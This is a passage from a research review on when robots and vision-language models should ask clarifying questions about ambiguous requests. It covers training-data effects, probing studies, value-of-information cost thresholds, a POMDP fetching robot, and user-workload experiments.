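The scoring doesn't reward caution either. Exact-set accuracy requires a box for every annotated target and no others. If the kitchen were a test case with only the user's intended mug annotated, a model that returned the most likely mug would score 1 with probability 0.40, and a model that returned all four would always score 0. The other measure, F1, gives partial credit. Boxes around both white mugs would earn 0.47 on average, compared with 0.40 for the most likely mug alone, but the robot would still have two mugs to choose from.

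A robot could combine the object detector's boxes with the grammar of the request, and treat a singular noun that matches four boxes as a reason to ask. This would depend on detector scores, which are often unreliable.

For models that return boxes, this explanation follows from the format of the data and needs little experimental support. It explains less about VLM planners, which can write any sentence. There is some evidence from the opposite case, however. *CLUE* points out that every dialogue in the InViG dataset contains at least one round of questions, and that a model trained on it always asks, even when the instruction is clear.

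### Demonstrations in which the words hardly matter

A VLA usually learns to reproduce the movements recorded while people steer a robot through a task many times. The recorded actions are arm movements, so a model trained only on them cannot ask a question, however uncertain it is, unless its designers add an output for asking. The demonstrations may also do little to train the model to use the wording of the instruction.

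Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace this to the way people collect robot data. An operator typically repeats one task in one scene, so the scene alone predicts the instruction. With $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \cdot \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

If images of the training kitchen are always paired with "bring me the white mug", then $p(\ell \mid v)$ is close to 1. Knowing the action adds no information about the instruction, so $p(\ell \mid v, a)$ is also close to 1. The two terms cancel and leave $p(a \mid v)$, a policy that depends only on the image.

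To test this, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and compared it with a model that was given them. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks in four suites. The table shows success rates in percent.

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
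| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so the model barely needed the instructions. In Goal, one scene supports ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by always doing the same task. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the image-only model succeeded 44.6% of the time and the ordinary model 47.8%.

This shows that most of the benchmark can be solved without language, but not that a normally trained VLA ignores language. The 97.4% on Goal suggests that the same design learns to use the words when the task requires it. The evidence from real robot recordings is also weaker than Lian and colleagues suggest. They call the image-only model's training error of 0.13 comparable to the ordinary model's 0.08, but it is more than 50% higher.

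Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran the complementary test by giving an empty instruction to VLAs that had been trained with instructions. The table shows success rates in percent with the correct instruction and then with the empty one, where the paper reports both.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 → 96.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | 98.0 → 12.0 |
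| X-VLA | 100.0 → 60.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91.0 → 31.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 92.6 → 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | – | 97.0 → 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – |

All four models tested on both Object and Goal did far worse on Goal without the instruction. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by 4 points without it, while SmolVLA's fell to zero, so training on redundant instructions doesn't always make a model ignore them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) likewise found that a model trained with one recipe ignored the redundant instruction, while a model trained with another still used it.

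A model can also use the words in an instruction without understanding them. When Grant and colleagues told $\pi_{0.5}$ not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

A policy that cannot identify the task from the instruction still acts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes OpenVLA-OFT falling back on a default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeding only when that task was the one requested. This is probably the closest example in these experiments to a model choosing without asking.

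Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much the words matter in a dataset. Their "scene entropy" is the uncertainty about the task $t$ that remains once the starting scene $s$ is known, averaged over the scenes:

$$H = \sum_s p(s)\, H_s, \qquad H_s = \sum_t p(t \mid s) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(t \mid s)}$$

Training data from a kitchen would have 2 bits if people fetched each of the four mugs equally often, and 0 if they always fetched the same one. LIBERO has 0.880 bits. Its Goal suite contributes about 0.83 of them, because its ten equally common tasks give 3.32 bits and it is one of four suites. Guo and colleagues built RoboFollow to have 3.782 bits, with up to 16 tasks per scene.

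They then trained nine policies on these scenes and scored how often each one attempted the right thing, whether or not the arm succeeded. Averaged over four types of scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 92% under familiar conditions and 15% with an empty instruction, so it was clearly using the words. But its score fell to 56% when the objects swapped places, and to 39% when the layout stayed the same and the instruction combined familiar properties in new ways. Several proposed remedies, including LangForce's training method, didn't raise scores under the changed conditions to the level of the familiar ones.

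*Seeing Is Not Reaching* offers an explanation for the drop after a swap. In its tests, the $\pi$ family of models responded to an object's name mostly by going to where that object had stood during training. When another object occupied that place, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the requested object in only 42 of 200 episodes. A policy that works this way doesn't compare the phrase with the objects in view, so a second mug wouldn't make it pause.

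*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the data is a cause and not just a correlate. In standard robot datasets, one instruction covers a whole episode, so a model may learn to treat it as a label for the task. Park, Kim and colleagues left the demonstrations unchanged but added descriptions of the robot's movements in each segment. Models trained with these descriptions moved in the direction specified by a correction about 84% of the time, compared with about 53% for models trained on the original text. Chance is 50%. However, the experiment tested how models carry out a task, not which object they take.

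There is strong evidence that common robot datasets let a policy succeed with little use of language. These experiments used clear instructions, wrong ones or none. They did not test instructions that fitted several objects or measure whether a policy would ask, so the connection to asking is an inference.

### Does training for helpfulness discourage questions?

A VLM planner can write "Which mug?" as easily as a plan, so an inability to ask can't explain why it doesn't. A common suspicion is that the cause is preference training, in which people or another model compare two responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater comparing a question with a complete answer sees the answer's benefit immediately, but the question's benefit comes a turn later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) avoids this problem by having annotators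 judge a question by the answer it leads to. It still breaks ties in favor of answering directly, to prevent unnecessary questions.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested how preference training affects when a text-only model asks for clarification. They trained Mistral 7B to follow instructions, then trained it further on the preference dataset UltraFeedback, saving ten versions along the way. Each version wrote the supporter's next message in emotional-support conversations, and the researchers compared these messages with what the human supporter had written. Versions with more preference training tended to agree less with the human supporters about when to ask a clarification question (a correlation of −0.78). In UltraFeedback itself, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

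The same experiment gives no evidence that preference training reduces clarification questions. They appeared in 0.47% of messages before training and 0.93% after it, with margins of error of about 0.5 and 0.8 points. The correlation rests on very few questions, which is a reason for caution. The share of follow-up questions, which ask for more information rather than what the speaker meant, did fall from 20.0% to 16.0%. *STaR-GATE* (2024) also states that preference training can reduce follow-up questions, but it cites Shaikh and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

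There appears to be no direct evidence for robots. A direct test would give a VLM planner the same ambiguous instructions before and after preference training, and none of these studies does that. The explanation also doesn't apply to a VLA trained only to imitate demonstrations.

Human conversation may provide few examples of people asking which object was meant. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues from a collaborative building game and found only one case in which a person's later question came close to addressing an ambiguous reference. Unresolved ambiguities tended to cause confusion later. The language model tested on the same dialogues sometimes asked directly. People don't always ignore ambiguity, since they usually declined to answer the unclear questions in AbstainEQA. But a player in the building game has less reason to interrupt, because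 they can move a block back.

### Not noticing, or noticing and not asking

A planner that fetches one of four mugs without asking may have missed the other three, or it may have detected all four and picked one anyway. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) treats detecting the ambiguity and then responding to it as separate steps. A benchmark that records only the response can't show which step failed. Yeke and colleagues labeled many of GPT-5.4's replies as arbitrary choices, but those labels don't show what the model had detected. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents "fail to recognize" ambiguous questions, which is a stronger claim than their abstention rates alone can support.

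One way to separate the steps is to ask a model whether a request is ambiguous and compare its judgment with what it does by default. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) did this with ten language models and 1,000 text-only factual questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When just given the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

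This gap is less impressive than it looks. Several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so their correct verdicts are weak evidence that they detected ambiguity. Asking for a judgment also prompts the model to look for ambiguity, so a correct verdict doesn't show that it would have detected the ambiguity while answering. Su and Cardie attribute the gap to rewards but don't test that explanation.

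Researchers can avoid asking a model a leading question by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to see whether they contain a given piece of information. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) used a probe to look for ambiguity in questions about images, such as "What is the man holding?" when several men are in view. The probe used the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from just before the model began to answer. It classified 77.2% of the questions correctly on one dataset, ClearVQA, and 93.8% on another, *AQuA*. On ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL and two other models of similar size almost never asked for clarification by default.

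Even when told what to do, Qwen3-VL used less information than the probe could find. When prompted to ask if the referent was unclear, it asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous ClearVQA questions. Across ambiguous and clear questions, it responded appropriately 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that never asked. On *AQuA*, where the prompt told it to list the plausible answers, it responded appropriately 64.2% of the time. This gap between the probe and the responses is the closest these experiments come to showing that a VLM registers an ambiguous referent and answers anyway.

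The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from hundreds of labeled examples what each dataset counts as ambiguous, while Qwen3-VL had only a prompt. The probe may also have picked up on wording, because ClearVQA creates its ambiguous questions by removing or blurring details in clear ones.

A probe also can't show that a model uses the information encoded in its activations. Jiang and colleagues probed the robot policies that reached for a scene's usual object instead of the one requested. The probes recovered the requested object with high accuracy, but the arm still went for the usual one in 86.5% to 98.3% of the simulated trials.

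Showing that a signal affects a model's behavior requires changing the signal. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) tests this in text-only models by altering the neurons that carry the ambiguity signal and checking whether the model switches from answering to abstaining. Riedler and colleagues instead computed the difference between activations for responses that acknowledged the ambiguity and activations for responses that settled on one object, then added it to the model's activations while it wrote. Together with the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL's rate of asking on ambiguous ClearVQA questions from 44% to 92%.

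But the combination also produced many unnecessary questions. Across the three models and both datasets, it made the models ask or list several answers on 86.4% of the ambiguous questions and 66.3% of the clear ones. When Riedler and colleagues used the probe to determine whether to encourage or suppress this behavior, the rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%. So the models could produce the right kind of response, but they needed a separate mechanism, here the probe, to determine when to use it.

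The remaining errors suggest that both steps can fail. On ClearVQA, the probe misjudged the question in 72% to 95.5% of these errors. On *AQuA*, the probe was right in 58% to 83% of them, but the model still responded in the wrong way. These figures are for the combined system, since all three models relied on a probe of Qwen3-VL's activations.

*FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, reports that open models encode the type of ambiguity, even without instruction training, and concludes that the bottleneck is in acting on that information. But its evidence that models don't ask comes from closed models, whose activations researchers can't inspect, so it doesn't show that the same model both encodes the ambiguity and fails to ask.

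In robot scenes, there is better evidence that smaller models don't notice the ambiguity. On JAG-D, under most of the prompts shown earlier, Qwen3-VL missed more than half of the cases with several objects of the same class. Reluctance to ask can't explain this, because the task was only to label instructions. On RoboAbstention, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini abstained far more often after the prompt changed, which suggests they can often detect problems they ignore by default. But every instruction there called for abstention, so the increase could partly reflect general caution.

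A cleaner test would keep the instruction fixed at "bring me the mug" and show one mug in some images and four in others, so that the planner couldn't tell from the wording whether it should ask. The experimenter would record what the planner does by default and then, in a separate session, ask it how many objects fit the instruction. If it counts one mug when there are four, it needs better perception. If it counts four but still fetches one without asking, a different prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

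## When is a question worth what it costs?

Asking "Which mug?" takes a few seconds of the user's time, and bringing the wrong mug usually wastes more. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's best candidate is the target, $L$ the cost of a wrong choice, and $c$ the cost of a question that the user answers fully and correctly. A robot that acts at once is wrong with probability $1-p$, so it loses $(1-p)L$ on average. A robot that asks pays $c$ and then brings the right object. It should therefore ask when

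$$(1-p)L > c$$

and act without asking only when

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose fetching the wrong mug wastes 60 seconds, mostly on the second trip, and asking a question takes 10. The robot should then ask whenever its probability of being right is below 0.83. The probability that the user meant the white mug on the counter is 0.40, so fetching it without asking would waste 36 seconds on average, and the robot should ask. In the earlier case where the user stands next to that mug with a teapot, the probability is 0.95 and the expected loss is 3 seconds, so asking would take more time than it saves. When either white mug will do, the probability of success is 0.70 and the expected loss is 18 seconds, so the robot should still ask.

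In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In the kitchen, learning which mug the user wants is worth 36 seconds, or 26 after accounting for the question. A fact that can't change the robot's choice is worth nothing, however uncertain the robot is about it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this principle in a benchmark that values each hidden fact by the regret that can arise if the agent never learns it. The benchmark also includes control facts that leave the best plan unchanged.

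### From a mug to a medicine bottle

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a mistake is than a question. A designer can therefore estimate it from the number of questions a user would answer to avoid one mistake. If a user would answer six questions to avoid getting the wrong mug, the threshold is 0.83. If getting the wrong medicine bottle is a hundred times as bad, the number rises to 600 and the threshold to 0.998. A robot that is 95% sure should fetch the mug but ask about the medicine, because fetching a bottle without asking has an expected loss of 300 seconds.

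The time a user needs to answer a question also varies. It might be 40 seconds if the user has to interrupt a phone call.

| Situation | Question costs | Mistake costs | Act if $p$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, user free | 10 s | 60 s | 0.83 |
| Mug, user on the phone | 40 s | 60 s | 0.33 |
| Medicine, user free | 10 s | 6,000 s | 0.998 |
| Medicine, user on the phone | 40 s | 6,000 s | 0.993 |

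During the call, the robot should bring the white mug from the counter, even though it will be wrong six times in ten. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that when one person supervises several tasks, each question uses attention that the other tasks may need. But an agent with other work can continue it while waiting for an answer, which makes asking early more attractive.

By the same numbers, a robot that asks about every request spends 10 seconds on each, while one that never asks loses 36 seconds on requests like "bring me the mug" and nothing on clear ones. Always asking is the better of these two crude policies if more than 28% of requests are as ambiguous as the mug request.

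In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule appointments. He assigned a utility to each combination of what the program did and whether the user wanted its help. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants help, and the best option changes where the lines cross. This typically gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one. A robot that fetches objects rarely needs the lower threshold because the user has already requested something. LookOut also let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

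More recent work applies the idea to language models. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four text tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high. In open-ended tasks, an agent may have no fixed list of candidates to evaluate, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the agent sample several possible questions and actions. The agent asks only if the best question, minus the penalty for asking it, is worth more than the best action.

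All of these methods need someone to decide how much worse a mistake is than a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) has the user choose a success rate instead. The robot keeps enough options to include the right one at that rate, and asks whenever more than one is left. A success rate is easier to specify, but a single rate would treat the mug and the medicine bottle alike. A designer who sets a stricter rate for medicine is still judging some mistakes to be worse than others, just less explicitly.

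### Unequal mistakes and unreliable answers

The basic rule assumes that all wrong choices cost the same. If they don't, let $L_{ij}$ be the cost of bringing object $i$ when the target is $j$, with no cost when they match. The robot should ask when even the safest choice has an expected loss greater than $c$:

$$\min_i \sum_j p_j L_{ij} > c$$

For example, the white mug on the counter might contain someone's coffee, which the robot would pour out. If taking this mug by mistake loses 300 seconds and every other mistake still loses 60, the expected loss is 180 seconds for that mug, 42 for the white one on the shelf, 48 for the red one and 54 for the blue one. A 10-second question is still the best option. If the question took 50 seconds, however, the robot should bring the white mug from the shelf, even though the one on the counter is more likely to be the target. Ren and colleagues give a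 similar example, in which a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and one of the two bowls is metal. Heating the metal bowl by mistake could start a fire, while heating the other by mistake would only waste time.

Answers can also fail to identify the target. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, showed people photographs of similar objects and had them answer one question about which object they wanted. A vision-language model then used the answer to locate the target. It succeeded between 73.7% and 88.5% of the time, depending on how the robot chose its question. Some failures may have been due to the model rather than the answer, because its bounding box had to match the target's very closely.

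If a robot follows the answer and ends up with the right object with probability $r$, asking costs $c + (1-r)L$. It should then act without asking when

$$p \ge r - \frac{c}{L}$$

An $r$ of 0.885 lowers the threshold for the mug from 0.83 to 0.72, and an $r$ of 0.737 lowers it to 0.57. When the user says "the white mug", the better candidate's probability is also roughly 0.57, so a question that often fails would be barely worth asking.

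By this formula, a robot that is 95% sure which medicine bottle the user meant shouldn't ask when $r$ is 0.885, even though a mistake would be extremely harmful. That is correct for a robot that blindly follows one answer, because the answer is less reliable than its own judgment. A better robot combines the answer with its own judgment. Suppose there are two bottles, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If the user confirms the likelier one, its probability rises to 0.993, and a second confirmation raises it to 0.999, provided that the two answers wouldn't be wrong for the same reason. If the user names the other bottle, the probability of the first falls to 0.71, and the robot should ask again. Neither reply to the first question changes which bottle is more likely, so one question alone is worth nothing, but a series of questions is worth a great deal. A robot has to plan more than one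 step ahead to take this into account.

### A robot that points and asks "this one?"

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard way to plan several steps ahead when the agent can't observe something important. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it after every observation. It chooses actions for their expected total reward, including the reward from what it might learn.

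*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to a robot that hands objects to people. In its model, FETCH-POMDP, the hidden state variable is the object the user wants. The robot can pick an object, which ends the interaction; point at one and ask "this one?"; or wait for the user to say or do more. Picking the right object earns 10 points, picking the wrong one loses 12.5, asking a question loses 6, and waiting loses 1. These penalties started as durations in seconds, and Whitney and colleagues then tuned them for speed and accuracy. A wrong pick is 22.5 points worse than a right one, so if one question is enough to identify the object, the confidence threshold for picking without asking is $1 - 6/22.5$, or about 0.73.

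The robot updates its belief from three sources: yes-or-no words, other words and pointing gestures. If $b(i)$ is the current probability of object $i$, the new one is

$$b'(i) \propto b(i)\; p(\text{reply} \mid i, \text{object asked about})\; p(\text{words} \mid i)\; p(\text{gesture} \mid i)$$

The model assumes that a "yes" or "no" is truthful 99% of the time. Each object has a list of words people might use for it, and when the user says one of them, that object becomes more likely. For gestures, the model measures the angle between the user's arm and the direction of each object, and allows for an error with a standard deviation of 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees.

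In the kitchen, the robot would start by pointing at the white mug on the counter. If the user says only "no", that mug's probability drops from 0.40 to 0.01, and the white mug on the shelf becomes the most likely, at 0.50. If the user says "no, the white one", the word "white" counts six times as much for a white mug as for the others, assuming word lists of equal length. The probability of the white mug on the shelf then rises to 0.85, and the robot can fetch it without asking another question. This inference follows from the update, so the robot needs no special rule for it.

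With these rewards, asking one question is only slightly better than guessing if the user answers just "yes" or "no" and the robot must then pick. Picking at once earns −3.5 points on average, and asking once before picking earns −2.9, because a "no" still leaves three mugs. A question that identified the right mug would raise the average to 4. FETCH-POMDP plans two actions ahead by simulating ten possible observations after each action, so it can consider further questions.

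Whitney and colleagues tested the system with 16 people and a Baxter robot. Two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons lay on a table, and each person requested particular objects by speaking and pointing. For half of the participants, the objects were far apart and easy to distinguish by pointing. For the other half, matching objects lay 15 centimeters apart and the participant stood 3.2 meters away. Everyone completed 18 trials with FETCH-POMDP, 18 with a robot that never asked questions, and 18 with one that always asked at least one question and kept asking until it was 95% confident.

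When the objects were close together, FETCH-POMDP was right 11.1 percentage points more often than the robot that never asked and was 1.05 seconds faster than the robot that always asked. When they were far apart, all three were right more than 97% of the time, and FETCH-POMDP was 3.28 seconds faster than the robot that always asked. Over both layouts, FETCH-POMDP was more accurate than the robot that never asked but took about the same time. The paper therefore doesn't fully support the claim in *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), a Brown University news article, that the system was significantly better than both alternatives in accuracy and speed.

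Asking more questions didn't make the robot more accurate, because the speech recognizer could misrecognize each answer. For instance, it repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". Modern recognizers are much better, but each extra question can still add errors when the channel is noisy.

### What questions cost the people who answer them

In these calculations, a question costs only time. It can also interrupt, tire or annoy the user, and researchers have tried to measure this.

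In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied potential users of a robot that feeds people: 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without limitations. During an online session of about an hour and a half, a "robot" interrupted them every minute or two with a question, sometimes while they were adding numbers or transcribing a video. Participants rated the workload after each question on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group.

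Banerjee and colleagues used these ratings to predict the workload of each question, and built a robot that asks how to pick up a piece of food only when its uncertainty outweighs that workload. In a test with 19 people, it succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and it increased workload 47% less than one that always asked. In a simulation, its performance depended heavily on the workload estimate. With the workload model for people without limitations, the robot's average task score was 0.67. With the model for people with limitations, it asked less and scored 0.34, barely above the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. A failed attempt may also be worse for people who can't feed themselves, so raising only the estimated workload of questions could serve them badly.

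In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 32 participants worked face to face with a robot, in four groups of eight. Depending on the group, the robot either confirmed every request before acting or never did, and either understood requests correctly or misread them in plausible ways. Each person stocked a grocery shelf and prepared a mock injection for a critically ill patient. People reported more effort when the robot confirmed, but this increase seems to come from the groups whose robot understood correctly. When the robot misunderstood, the estimates suggest that confirming reduced effort, as the cost rule would predict, but this reversal was not statistically significant. The statistics may also be unreliable, because four quite different coefficients have the same, implausibly small standard error.

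The interviews are more informative. One participant, whose robot confirmed requests it had already understood, "just wanted to press a skip button". People generally thought confirmations were unnecessary for the groceries, unless a request could mean several things. They appreciated them more when preparing the injection. One participant whose robot never confirmed took over the checking, asking it questions to make sure it would take the right box of powder. Six people said the stakes didn't affect how they felt, because they knew it was a simulation.

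Users may also tolerate fewer questions over time. *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Smith and Dragone, 2024) reports a video study with more than 100 participants. According to *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the results suggest that a robot should confirm explicitly at first, later act while saying what it is doing, and eventually act without asking. A robot that has learned the user's favorite mug would ask less anyway, because $p$ would be higher.

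Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chat assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment, and half of them first answered two clarification questions about their preferences. That half was more satisfied but didn't trust the assistant more. They spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the responses that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%. The questions alone may not explain this, because the responses also fitted these participants' preferences better. If the effect carries over to robots, a user who has just answered "the white one" may not check what the robot brings.

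### Acting first and accepting correction

If the user can see the robot, it may be better for it to reach for the likeliest mug and let the user object. Suppose the user catches a fraction $s$ of mistakes early, at a cost of $k$ each. The average cost of a mistake is then

$$L' = sk + (1-s)L$$

If the user catches 90% of mistakes and each catch loses 8 seconds, the average time lost to a wrong mug drops from 60 seconds to about 13. The threshold for acting without asking falls to 0.24, so the robot should reach for the white mug on the counter even if the probability that the user meant that one is only 0.40. If the robot picks the right mug, the user doesn't have to say anything.

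Horvitz's design principles support this approach. He recommends limiting the trouble that wrong guesses cause, making actions easy to stop, and doing less when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Similarly, a robot can set off for the kitchen before it knows which mug to bring, and ask on the way. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* also concludes that a robot can act without confirmation and occasionally make mistakes when little is at stake and the user can interrupt.

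This depends on the user noticing the mistake. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered no questions identified the error in 38% of the flawed responses. A wrong mug is easier to spot than a broken requirement in a paragraph of text, but a user in another room won't see the robot reach for it. If users caught 38% of the robot's mistakes, the threshold would be 0.75 and the robot should ask. Repeated mistakes may also do more harm than the delays alone. One participant whose robot kept misunderstanding without checking became "a bit resentful" and didn't want it as a colleague.

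The argument for acting first is weakest when a mistake can't be undone. Even if the user catches 90% of mistakes with the medicine bottle, the remaining 10% keep the average loss above 600 seconds and the threshold at 0.98. But fetching the bottle is reversible until the user takes the medicine, so the robot could wait and ask at the handover, when the user can read the label. At a probability of 0.95, waiting adds an average of 3 seconds for wasted trips, which is worthwhile if seeing the label lowers the chance of taking the wrong medicine by more than 0.05 percentage points.

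## What can the robot find out without asking?

A question takes the user's time, so a robot that is unsure which mug to bring should first consider what it can learn on its own. It can move its camera, watch where the user points, or draw on earlier conversations and the user's habits. All of these can narrow the candidates, but conversations and habits can also make a robot confident about the wrong one.

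### Look again, ask or commit

Liu and Yang let a VLM choose between three actions: take another image from a new position, ask the user a question, or select an object. After each new image or answer, the VLM chooses again, using everything gathered so far. It makes each choice directly, without calculating probabilities or costs.

They tested this on a robot arm with a camera on its hand, in nine tabletop scenes. For comparison, they ran three methods that never moved the camera. One asked the user to confirm its preferred candidate, one offered a choice between the candidates in the first image, and one picked a candidate without asking. Each of the four methods had one trial per scene, for 36 trials in total.

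| What the robot had to find out | Looks and asks | Confirms one candidate | Offers a choice | Just picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on a partly hidden box top | right, 3 views | right, 1 question | right, 1 question | right |
| Small print on a book | right, 3 views | right, 1 question | right, 1 question | wrong |
| Volume number on one of two books | right, 16 views | right, 1 question | right, 1 question | wrong |
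| Title on one of two books | right, 1 view | right, 1 question | right, 1 question | wrong |
| Label on one of two boxes | right, 2 views | right, 1 question | right, 1 question | right |
| Medicine, purpose unstated | right, 1 view, 1 question | right, 1 question | right, 1 question | no basis for choice |
| Medicine, named only in the answer | right, 2 views, 1 question | right, 2 questions | right, 1 question | wrong |
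| Medicine outside the first view | right, 3 views, 1 question | wrong, 1 question | wrong, 1 question | wrong |
| Medicine farther out of view | right, 1 view | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | **9** | **7** | **7** | **2** |

In the first five scenes, looking was no more accurate than asking. It replaced five questions with 25 extra views, which may or may not be a good trade. Suppose a look costs $v$ and settles the matter with probability $d$, and the robot otherwise has to ask a question that costs $c$. Looking first costs $v + (1-d)c$ on average, so it beats asking at once when

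$$v < dc$$

If a look takes 2 seconds and a question takes 10, looking first is worthwhile only if it has a better than 20% chance of showing which object the user meant. If the user is on the phone and the question would take 40 seconds, the chance only needs to be above 5%. But the 16 views needed to find the volume number would take 32 seconds, which is longer than the 10-second question.

The last two scenes are better evidence for looking, because the requested box was outside the first image and a robot couldn't find it by asking about the boxes in that image. In one trial, the user said yes to a wrong box. In the same scene, though, the robot that could look said the requested medicine was not in view, asked about two other boxes, and found the right one only after the user repeated the name.

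Looking can also help the robot ask a better question. When the user didn't say what the medicine was for, the robot with a fixed camera asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern", while the other robot had read the packages and could offer three medicines by name. The user answered with a stomach complaint, which arguably fits two of the three, the digestive tablets and the probiotics. Liu and Yang still counted the trial as a success because they let the user's answer define the target in both scenes with an unstated preference. Each method had one trial per scene, so the totals are best read as a demonstration that the approach can work.

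### An agent that checks its own description

Another view helps only if the model describes it correctly. In *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that checks its perception before asking the user. The agent starts at a random place in a simulated home with a request such as "Find the picture". The home contains, on average, about five other objects of the same kind, and the agent can ask open-ended questions as it searches.

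When the agent's detector finds a picture, a VLM describes it. A language model then writes questions about missing details, such as what the picture shows, and the VLM answers them from the image. Because the VLM may invent details, the language model also writes check questions, such as "Is the wall light-blue?", which the VLM must answer with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent computes its uncertainty from the probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ of the three answers:

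$$u = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log p_k$$

This is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when the three are equally likely. The agent treats an answer as certain if $u$ is at most 0.75, and otherwise drops the detail. If the VLM answers "Is the mug white?" with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, $u$ is 0.36 and the agent keeps the detail. With 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, $u$ is 0.82 and the agent drops it. The threshold is rather lenient, however. If the VLM is evenly split between "yes" and "no" and gives "I don't know" no probability, $u$ is only 0.63, so the agent still treats the answer as certain.

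Finally, the language model scores how well the cleaned-up description matches what the user has said so far. At 7 or above, the agent treats the target as found and stops. Below 5, it moves on without asking the user anything. In between, it asks a question and adds the answer to its list of facts about the target.

The table shows success rates in percent for this agent, the same navigation system without the checking and questions, and the best of three policies trained for navigation.

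| Test set | Episodes | With questions | Questions per success | Without questions | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 831 | 7.42 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 8.78 |
| Familiar categories, new names | 359 | 14.38 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 15.88 |
| New categories | 459 | 6.67 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 4.58 |

The agent asked few questions when it succeeded, but it failed in about 91% of all episodes, and the count leaves out any questions it asked in those failures. Many of the failures probably have little to do with ambiguity. When Taioli and colleagues selected 40 episodes in which the target was detectable, the agent succeeded in 42.5%, both with real people and with a simulated user. The real people answered 1.29 questions per success.

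In a separate comparison, the agent with neither self-checking nor the rule for skipping poor matches succeeded 9.2% of the time and asked 3.6 questions per success. Adding only self-checking raised the number of questions to 4.6 per success, while adding both reduced it to 1.7 and raised the success rate to 14.5%. A likely explanation is that the agent can safely skip an object only if the description of it is reliable.

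### Pointing at "that one"

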